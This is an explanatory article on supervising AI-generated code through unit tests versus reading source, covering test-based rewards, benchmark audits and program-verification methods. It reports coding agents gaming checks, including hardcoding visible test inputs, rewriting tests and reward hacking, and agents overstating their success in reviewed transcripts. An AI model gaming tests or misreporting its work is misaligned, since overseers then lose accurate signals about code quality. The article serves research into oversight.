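# Unit tests and code review as supervision of AI-generated programs

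## Tests, source code and two ways of supervising a program writer

A programmer can check whether a program is correct by running it or reading it. Running it means choosing some inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Reading it means following the source code, the text that the computer carries out, and working out what it would do with any input. Software teams have long done both. AI researchers took up the choice between them when language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to write programs in large quantities and developers began to train those models on the results of automatic checks. If such a check accepts incorrect programs, bad code gets through and the model learns to write more of it.

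### Specifications and unit tests

Either way of judging needs a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do, in ordinary words or in a formal language. For example, a specification might require a function (a named piece of code that accepts an input and returns a result) to accept a year and return true if it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, and false otherwise. A year is a leap year in that calendar if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not, because it is divisible by 100 but not by 400 (Journal of Accountancy).

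A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an *expected result* decided beforehand. Suppose the person ordering the leap-year function writes five tests: 1996, 2000 and 2004 should give true, and 1999 and 2001 should give false. Here are three candidate programs in Python, where `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4.

```python
def program_a(year):
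    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def program_b(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def program_c(year):
    return year in [1996, 2000, 2004]
```

All three programs pass all five tests. Program A applies the full leap-year rule. Program B checks only divisibility by 4, so it gives the wrong answer for three years in every four hundred, including 1900 and 2100. Program C looks the year up in a list of the three leap years that appear in the tests, so it wrongly returns false for 2008. Programmers call this *special-casing*, which means that the code checks for particular test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general task. A grader makes a *false accept* if it passes B or C, and a *false reject* if it fails A.

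A well-known mistake similar to program B's occurred in Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program that treated 1900 as a leap year. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, this made leap years easier to handle and harmed almost no calculations. Microsoft copied the error into Excel so that both programs would number days the same way and users could move worksheets between them. Unlike program B, Excel handles the other century years correctly. Microsoft has not corrected the error because doing so would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Excel's 29 February 1900 is a bug according to the calendar, but it is correct if the specification reads "number the days as Lotus did". A test checks what its writer believes the specification requires, so under that specification a writer who followed the calendar would write an incorrect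 test.

It also matters whether the program writer can see the tests. *Visible tests* are those the writer can see or run while working. *Held-out tests* stay hidden from the writer and are used only for judging. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. An AI agent gets a written specification and a visible suite that tests each feature separately; for a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out suite tests features in combination, such as a join, a grouping and a filter in one query, without adding requirements to the specification. A program that meets the specification should therefore pass both suites. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler", supposedly a translator from source code to machine instructions, that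 stored the visible test inputs in a table, like a much larger version of program C.

### What a test result or a review decides

Developers use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call training on unit tests a standard recipe and define its two usual rewards. Let a problem have K tests, and let s_k equal 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is then

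r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The binary reward is 1 when r = 1 and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is r. A function that returns true for every year passes three of the five leap-year tests, so it earns 0 under the binary reward and 0.6 under the pass-rate reward. Programs A, B and C earn 1 under both. Developers turned to the pass rate because sometimes no attempt at a hard problem passes every test, so every binary reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, the pass-rate reward did not reliably produce better models.

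In group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of programs for the same problem. Each program's push, upward or downward, equals its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group consists of programs A, B and C and the function that always returns true, the binary rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Programs A, B and C each receive a push of about +0.58, so the lookup table gets the same push as the calendar rule. The function that always returns true receives about −1.73.

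The arrangement is common in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes running answers to programming-contest problems against predefined test cases. Coding agents, which are models that issue commands and edit files on a computer, train in much the same way. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues at the company KunlunMeta took their rewards from checks that the agent could not observe. They also describe a second procedure, which replays the agent's edits in a clean, isolated copy of the environment and runs the tests there.

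Such edits make up a *patch*, a proposed change to existing code. Somebody usually reads a patch before a team accepts it. *Code review* is judging a program or a change by reading its source, whether the reader is a person or a model. Google has published an account of how its engineers review code. The author uploads a patch with a description, and a tool displays the difference between the old code and the new. One or more other engineers comment and the author revises, repeatedly if needed, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". With few exceptions, no change enters Google's code without that mark. Reviewers look for bugs and for proper tests, but Google attaches more importance to whether other engineers can understand the change now and as the code grows, which a test suite does not measure.

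Teams can require both signals before accepting a change. *About protected branches*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, lists them as separate settings that a project can use alone or together. One requires a chosen number of approving reviews, and the other requires automated checks, typically test runs, to finish without a failure. Models that read code can also supply a reward. The survey of rewards for coding agents in *CodeMidas* (2026) includes a method that scores patches against a written rubric without running tests.

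### Outcome supervision and process supervision

The terms for comparing these signals come from work on mathematics. *Outcome supervision* is feedback based only on the final result, and *process supervision* is feedback on the steps that led there. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) assigns each step h a reward r_h. Process supervision reveals each reward separately, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum.

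Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind made the first thorough comparison on language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained models to answer grade-school word problems in written steps. One model learned only from whether its final number was right, and another learned from complete solutions that people had written. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among problems with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's, though the raters disagreed enough to make these figures noisy. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks, 12, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

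Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI took up the comparison on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps and used them to train a reward model, which scores another model's solutions. When the reward model picked the best of many candidate solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of a sample of test problems, a higher share than for a reward model trained only on final answers.

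Both studies are now dated. Their problems are far too easy for current models, and DeepSeek's developers used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for steps or for outcomes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces that project, records why they gave up on scoring steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge of steps also invites *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward.

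The terms are still in use, as is a rule of thumb from Uesato and colleagues that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits other tasks. Much of the argument about AI-generated programs is over whether a test suite is ever such a measure. The five leap-year tests are reliable, because every expected result is right, but they are badly incomplete.

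### Why source code looks like process

A test result fits the definition of outcome supervision because it shows whether the program's output matched the expected output. Source code seems to fit process supervision instead. It resembles a worked solution to a word problem, except that it lists the operations that turn any permitted input into an output, not just the steps from one question to one answer. A reader can check those operations piece by piece, and they are already divided into lines and functions, whereas DeepSeek's developers had trouble defining a step in general reasoning.

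Ought, the research organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit, drew the comparison with programming months before DeepMind's study appeared. Its essay *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022) places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. Builders at the process end break a task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly, while those at the outcome end tune the whole system against a measure of final results. Ought argues that people already trust a lot of work because of how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and modules were well understood. Programmers likewise expect an algorithm to behave as intended "because they reason about what each function and line does" and about how the pieces fit together.

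Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere between outcome-based and process-based supervision, and used a search engine as an example. An outcome-based engine adjusts its ranking until users rate the results highly. A process-based engine breaks "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and answers each one separately. A mixed engine keeps the smaller questions and uses the ratings only to decide how much weight to give each one. A software team that reads every patch and also runs the tests similarly combines the two kinds of supervision.

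A reviewer can quickly tell the leap-year programs apart by reasoning through them line by line. Program C has three years typed into the code, so anyone who reads it can see without running it that 2008 will come out wrong. The error in program B is harder to spot because the reviewer has to remember the exception for century years, and one who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will approve it. Each program passes all five tests, so the results give no reason to prefer one. Two more tests, for 1900 and 2008, would expose both wrong programs, but someone would have to think of testing those years.

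Still, Ought's remark is about programmers who understand how their own algorithm works. A reviewer of AI-generated code reads a finished text, which may not show how the model arrived at it. A coding agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its commands, files opened, edits and test runs, and this record could also be called the "process". Researchers have used the word both ways. *RM -RF* (2026) describes reward models that score code line by line, while a system surveyed in *CodeMidas* scores an agent's actions.

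There are four competing views on how to supervise a program writer. The first is that checking the program's behaviour is enough, and the second is that somebody must read the source. The third is that both methods give the same verdict if the specification is strong enough. The fourth is that the line between process and outcome depends on how one describes the task. People also disagree about three questions of fact: how often programs that pass their tests are wrong, what reviewers catch and miss, and how each signal affects models when developers train or select on it.

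## The case for judging a program by what it does

Most people who use a program never see its source. They see a bank balance or a train booking, and any program that reliably got these right would serve them equally well. Those who hold the first view therefore judge a program by running it. They treat its source much as programmers treat the machine instructions a compiler produces, which hardly anyone reads.

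Doug Turnbull, who teaches engineers to build search software, argued in a 2026 blog post that tests are becoming the real source code and that agents "compile" programs from them. At the extreme, a team stops looking at the code and has opinions only about what it should output. If the agent gets something wrong, the team concludes that a test was missing. Turnbull does not expect anyone to write all the tests beforehand, since a model can produce an ordinary login screen from a short prompt. The team treats the result like old code written by people who have left the company, and adds tests from the outside in, starting with the most important functions.

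Tests also have practical advantages over readers. They take few resources to run repeatedly, and reassuring comments in the code don't affect their results. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Chinese Qwen models, rates unit tests as relatively hard to game and able to run at scale with few resources. Human experts are also hard to fool, but there are too few of them. Models that judge code need few resources too, but a model in training learns to exploit them. When the Qwen team graded web pages, for example, judges that only inspected the source were vulnerable to length, while a judge that operated the page in a live browser resisted it. The team concedes that unit tests cover only "a thin layer of intent".

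A reader can also reject a program that is right. Here is a fourth candidate for the leap-year task:

```python
def program_d(year):
    return year % 16 == 0 if year % 25 == 0 else year % 4 == 0
```

Program D is correct for every year, although neither 100 nor 400 appears in its code. A year divisible by 25 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, which for such a year is the same as being divisible by 16. A reviewer looking for the familiar rule might well reject the program, but it would pass the tests for 1900 and 2000.

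### More code than people can read

The most pressing argument for this view is that agents write code faster than people can review it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani (2026) says review used to keep up through a happy accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior engineer could write it. Agents have reversed this. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, concludes that manual line-by-line review made sense when people wrote the code but cannot keep pace with agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes automation as moving the bottleneck from one stage to the next. Writing code was the first bottleneck. Once Claude Code had removed it, review became the next, and Anthropic assigned a team of Claude instances to work on review.

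Dan Shapiro's scale of AI-assisted programming, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarised in January, begins with autocomplete. In the middle, a person reviews everything the model writes, eventually as a full-time job. One level higher, people work on specifications and plans while agents do the rest. At the top is the "dark factory", where nobody looks at the code. Willison had seen a demonstration by one team that works this way.

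That team belongs to StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software. Its rules forbid humans to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026) says that the team did not get far until it added tests, and that agents then took shortcuts. A function that always returns true will pass a narrow test that expects true, and an agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code. The team therefore switched to *scenarios*, which describe something a user wants to do from beginning to end. It often keeps them outside the codebase, so that they work like held-out tests. A model judges the runs, and the team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The team built working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour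 and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so the account is evidence that a team can work this way, but not of how good the software is.

Other advocates are more cautious. William Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, starts from the constraint of not reading a line of code, admits that this is not yet safe, and wants tests, guardrails and monitoring to catch what review used to catch. Conor Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, has also stopped reading code but makes an exception for critical infrastructure and anything life-threatening. Osmani, in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), holds that every change still needs some review, though not necessarily by a human reading every line, and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

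The Claude Code team aims for the least human review time that does not raise incidents or *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). Claude writes roughly 90% of the product's code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team combines automated checks with AI reviews and asks for human approval according to risk. Because a person or an AI still reads the source, the team's practice supports a weaker claim than StrongDM's.

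He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured what happens when human review decreases. They followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a patch that its author asks a project to accept, and merging it means accepting it. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed at the company, so the study's main, conservative estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

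The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, although they should have become more common if the lost human review had been stopping many serious faults. Developers also did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features.

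Reverts are a coarse measure, however. A large increase in new changes dilutes their share, and they miss unnoticed defects and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. People at the company also still reviewed two changes in three, and models reviewed most of them. The result is a good argument for less human review, but a much weaker one for relying on behaviour alone.

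Human review is also becoming less common in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations on GitHub. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

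### How a code change becomes a test reward

Volume matters in training too, where a model makes far more attempts than people could read. The recorded history of open-source projects supplies tests for many of these attempts, because a programmer who fixes a bug usually adds tests for the fix. *The Verification Horizon* describes how an automated pipeline turns such a change into a reward:

1. Choose a merged pull request with a link to an *issue*, which is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature.
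2. Split the change into a *fix patch*, which alters the program, and a *test patch*, which adds or edits tests.
3. Restore the code to its state before the fix, in an isolated environment that has everything needed to run it.
4. Write a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
5. Apply the test patch alone. The script must return fail, because the bug is still there.
6. Apply both patches. The script must now return pass. If either check goes wrong, an agent repairs the script and tries again.
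7. Give the model the issue and the old code, run the script on the patch it writes, and return a reward for a pass and none for a fail.

SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, comes from the same kind of material. It also has *regression tests*, which must pass both before and after the fix, to catch patches that fix one thing but break another.

Suppose a project contains program B, which checks only divisibility by 4, and a user reports that it treats 1900 as a leap year. The original author replaced it with program A and added a test that 1900 gives false. Program B fails the new test and program A passes, so the task is valid, and the five old tests serve as regression tests. An agent now submits `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`. This passes every test but is wrong for 2100, so the grader falsely accepts it. If the author had instead put the century rule in a helper function,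 `is_century`, and the new test called that function directly, the grader would falsely reject program D, which is right for every year but has no such function.

Steps 5 and 6 cannot catch either mistake because they run the tests on only two programs, the broken one and the author's own repair. In training, a false reject penalises the model for writing correct code.

### Tests that reject correct programs

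The first objection to judging a program by its behaviour is that the tests may check for the wrong behaviour. Whoever wrote a test patch was checking one particular fix, and may have required details of that fix that are not in the issue.

OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of coding agents. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, three to a task, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. It stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the audited tasks for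 their difficulty, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the rest.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name crashed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had left out. For instance, one task came from a pull request that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

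OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. This makes unfair tests a bigger problem, because a model can pass them by remembering what they require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model correctly recalled which version of the web framework Django had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

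OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. It explained that tests from pull requests are often too strict because developers wrote them to validate a specific change, not as a general standard.

Such audits find faulty tests, but they do not count the correct programs those tests rejected. A failed patch does not prove that a test is faulty, since the patch itself may be wrong. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu tried to count these wrongly rejected programs in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* by loosening the tests and regrading the failures.

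They first had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests. The models judged whether the tests would pass every reasonable correct fix that a competent developer might write without seeing the tests or the original fix. A task counted as overspecified only when both models thought some such fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task was to stop a date field in Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year, but the test passed only if the field returned exactly the string "0-0-0".

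Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 patches that the 30 best-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified had written for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the tests for the issue without breaking a regression test. Without seeing the patches, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests where they checked details the description left open. A loosened test counted only if it still failed the unrepaired code and passed both the original fix and the patches that had passed before. Looser tests let more patches through even if the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither model had flagged.

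| Tasks | How the model loosened the tests | Failed patches | Share that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | It saw the reasons for the flags and could decline | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged by both models | It did not see the reasons and could decline | 2,186 | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | It had to loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |
| Flagged by neither | It could decline, and always did | 417 | 0% |

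The 61% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a loosened test can accept wrong ones. One loosened test for pylint would accept any absolute file path that names the tool, including wrong paths. The forced control has the same problem. Five tasks supplied 96 of its 120 newly passing patches, and in four of those tasks the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that declined to loosen those tests was also one of the two that had cleared them. The difference between 61% and 29% is the safer guide, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 50 percentage points. Even a 14-point difference would matter on a leaderboard where agents have similar scores. If every newly passing patch counted, 28 of the top 30 agents would change rank.

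### Auditing and repairing tests

Defenders of testing can reply that people can find and repair a bad test like any other fault. They can add that some of the worst tests don't really test behaviour. A test that requires a function called `get_annotation`, for example, checks how the program was written. Of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged in SWE-bench Verified, 39 had tests of this sort. The tests in the other 78 checked visible behaviour but accepted only one of several acceptable choices, such as the string "0-0-0". In those cases the specification is incomplete, and someone has to decide what the program should do.

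*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) carried out such a repair on the whole public set of 731 tasks, fixing 391 and discarding 89, which left 642. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the tests had required something that the instruction never stated, and the engineers usually fixed this by adding a short statement to the instruction. For example, one instruction now states that the program must remove the ending ".app" from an application's name. The engineers never changed a test to suit an instruction. When a test depended on how the original author happened to write the fix, they discarded the task, because describing the fix would have given the answer away. Another 228 repairs were to the machinery around the tests, such as scripts that ran a project's entire test suite and exhausted the computer's memory.

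The engineers also checked directly for false rejects. After one engineer revised an instruction, a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, wrote a program from the new text alone. They kept the revision only if that program passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the finished set, so hardly any tasks can still have tests that reject correct work by a capable agent.

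The 23 engineers spent 404 hours reading the instructions, tests and original fixes for the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. That is a lot of reading, but they had to do it only once, while a reviewer of programs has to start again with every new attempt. Models are also taking over part of the auditing. The Qwen team built a judge that explores each task and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. It was better at judging the instructions than the tests. Still, it found far more bad tasks among those a model had never solved than among those the model usually solved, so some tasks that looked hard were badly graded.

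Repair was much less successful for tests that were too weak. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks with such tests. The engineers did not write new tests, so they repaired only one task and discarded the other 33. One discarded task required an agent to add a cache, a store that keeps data ready for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

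## The case for reading the source

Anyone who read the source of such a cache would have found that it never stores anything. Supporters of the second view say that somebody has to read the code, because tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that no feasible amount of testing from the outside could establish that a circuit or a program was correct,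 and that the checker must take its internal structure into account. This was the reasoning behind his well-known remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Toward a theory of test data selection* qualifies this with a proof that properly structured tests can show the absence of errors, although the result is useful only to someone who can show that the tests are reliable.

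### Covering every year with four cases

Dijkstra lists three mental aids for understanding a program: enumeration, mathematical induction and abstraction. Enumeration means dividing the possibilities into cases and following the code through each one. Program A returns `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, and a reader can check it in four steps:

1. If the year is not divisible by 4, the part before `and` is false, so the program returns false.
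2. If the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, the part before `and` is true and so is `year % 100 != 0`. The program returns true.
3. If the year is divisible by 100 but not by 400, the part before `and` is true, because every multiple of 100 is a multiple of 4. Both conditions in the brackets are false, so the program returns false.
4. If the year is divisible by 400, the part before `and` is true and so is `year % 400 == 0`. The program returns true.

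The calendar gives the same four answers, and every year belongs to exactly one of the four groups. Program A is therefore right for all years, including those that nobody will ever test. The same division exposes the other two programs:

| Years | Calendar | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divisible by 4 | false | false | false |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | true | true | true only for 1996 and 2004 |
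| Divisible by 100 but not by 400 | false | **true** | false |
| Divisible by 400 | true | true | true only for 2000 |

None of the five tests covered the one group of years that program B gets wrong. Program C fails in two groups that the tests did cover, because it handles years within the same group differently. In programs A and B, 2004 and 2008 take the same route through the code, so a passing test for 2004 is good evidence that the program handles 2008 correctly, but in program C the same test is no evidence about 2008.

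### Loops and invariants

The number of times a loop repeats its instructions often depends on the input, so a reader cannot list every possible run. The usual solution goes back to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, much of which Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?* Turing compared checking a program to checking that 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104. Because of the carries, a checker who has only the total must redo the whole sum at one sitting. If whoever did the sum also writes down the column totals (34, 17, 29 and 23), the checker can verify each column separately. Turing wanted programmers to help checkers in the same way by writing *assertions*, statements about what is true at particular points in the program.

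*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) made this a general method. Floyd attaches an assertion to every connection between commands in a flowchart. For each command, the checker shows that if the assertion before it is true, the assertion after it will be too. If the opening assertion is true when the program starts, it follows by induction that the closing one is true when the program ends, however many times its loops run.

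Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave similar rules for program text. Hoare writes P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes. Programmers now call P the *precondition* and R the *postcondition*. To deal with a loop, the reader looks for a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. In Python it looks like this:

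```python
def divide(x, y):
    q, r = 0, x
    while r >= y:
        r = r - y
        q = q + 1
    return q, r
```

Suppose the precondition is that x and y are whole numbers, with x at least 0 and y greater than 0. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is at least 0 but less than y, which makes q the quotient and r the remainder. The invariant is that x = r + y × q and r is at least 0. For 17 divided by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q equals 17 every time. The general argument has three steps:

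1. Before the first pass, r = x and q = 0, so r + y × q = x.
2. A pass replaces r with r − y and q with q + 1. The new sum is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which equals r + y × q, so it is still x. The pass happens only if r is at least y, so r does not fall below 0.
3. The loop stops only when r is less than y. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.

Hoare's rules establish only that if the program finishes, its answer is right. To show that it does finish, Floyd looks for a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. Here that quantity is r, which shrinks by y on each pass and never goes below 0. The argument fails if y is 0, because r then stays the same and the loop never ends. The reader has thus found, without running the program, an input that makes it hang. Turing's example, which computes factorials by repeated addition, needs one loop inside another.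 Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives its invariants in a form a computer can check.

### Reading a program from the inside out

Programs with many branches have too many routes to follow one at a time. Six if-else choices in a row already allow 64. Linger, Mills and Witt (1979), in *Structured Programming*, a textbook written at IBM, teach programmers to read each piece once instead. In *stepwise abstraction*, the reader works out what the innermost piece does to the data and replaces it with a short, exact summary. The reader then moves outwards until a single summary covers the whole program. One of their examples, rewritten in Python, goes through a list of numbers:

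```python
def extremes(t):
    x = y = t[0]
    for v in t[1:]:
        if v > x:
            x = v
        elif v < y:
            y = v
    return x, y
```

The innermost piece, `if v < y`, sets y to the smaller of y and v. The piece around it sets x to the larger of x and v, but skips the check on y whenever x changes. This would miss a new minimum only if v were above x and below y. The reader can rule that out because x and y start out equal, x only rises and y only falls, so x is never below y. After each pass, x is therefore the largest number so far and y is the smallest, so the function returns the largest and smallest numbers in the list.

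This reading also shows which later changes would be dangerous. Suppose somebody assumes that any extreme starting values will do, so they start x at 0 and y at 1,000,000 and run the loop over the whole list. The function still gives the right answer for 5, 3, 8. But for 3, 5, 8 it returns 1,000,000 as the smallest number, because every value raises x and the program never checks y.

Linger and colleagues turn the method into questions for reviewers. For an if-else, reviewers ask whether the first branch does what the specification requires whenever the condition is true, and whether the second branch does so whenever it is false. For a loop, they ask whether it ends for every permitted input. Reviewers can use these questions informally and write out a full proof only for code that warrants one.

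### What a comparison of outputs leaves out

So far the reader has been after the same thing as the tester, namely whether the outputs are right. Reading can also reveal problems that tests of results rarely bring to light:

- Security holes may depend on an input that no tester would guess. If a login function returns `password == "xk-4471" or matches_record(user, password)`, it will pass every ordinary test with right and wrong passwords, but a reader can see the master password in the code.
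- Customers leave many requirements unstated. Few would think to forbid a login function from copying each password into a log file, and a function that does so returns the same answers as one that does not.
- Some conditions never come up in testing. The division loop hangs if y is 0, and `extremes` crashes on an empty list because `t[0]` does not exist.
- Two programs that behave identically can differ in how easy they are to maintain. If the calendar's exception for every 400th year became one for every 500th, a programmer could change one number in program A. In program D, which tests divisibility by 16 and 25, the programmer would first have to work out why those numbers are there.

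Testers can look for some of these problems too, by attacking a login page or inspecting the log files. But they have to think of the danger first, while someone who reads every line will at least come across the code that causes it. Readers have more trouble noticing missing code, such as an omitted permission check, because no line draws attention to it.

### Naur's theory in the programmer's head

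Program maintenance led the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur to argue, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), that programmers' main product is a *theory* in their heads and that the source code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, justify each part of the code, and see how best to adapt the program to a new demand.

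In Naur's main example, group A wrote a compiler and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated source, extensive design documents and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documents discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. Group A noticed this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

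Naur points out that a programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some fit the program's design and others damage it, and only a person who has the program's theory can tell them apart. This is a good reason not to judge changes by test results alone, but a weaker reason to rely on reading, since group B had the source and still got it wrong. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documentation alone, and recommends that a new team rewrite the program from scratch. Someone who reviews an agent's finished patch is in much the same position as group B, and if nobody reads the patch, no person has the theory.

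Naur's evidence is a handful of cases he experienced or heard about from those involved. He thought that only people could hold such a theory, because no set of rules could express it. But language models do not work from an explicit set of rules, and they can now explain, justify and adapt code well enough that it is an open question whether they can hold one.

### Fixing what goes wrong without reading

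A team that doesn't want to read code can wait for faults in it to show up and have an agent fix them. Boris Cherny has described stages of automation in which people stop asking whether anyone read the code and instead ask what context the model was missing. A counter-argument from 2026, aimed mainly at AI safety research, is that such a team removes only the errors its checks can detect. This argument depends on three claims: comparing code with a specification takes judgement, repeated fixing improves only what the checks measure, and people seldom investigate good news.

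The need for judgement is clearest in research code. A programming contest comes with an automatic checker, but an experiment has requirements that its designer may discover only along the way, such as how to handle unexpected data or rounding errors. Supporters also cite *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used a model to judge records of agents at work and found agents overstating their success in 34.7% of the transcripts in one collection and 5.7% in another. These results are a reason to distrust an agent's own report, but they don't show that comparing code with a specification takes judgement. For smaller tasks, people can often make the necessary judgements beforehand, as the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro did. The claim is therefore convincing for open-ended work and much weaker for well-defined tasks.

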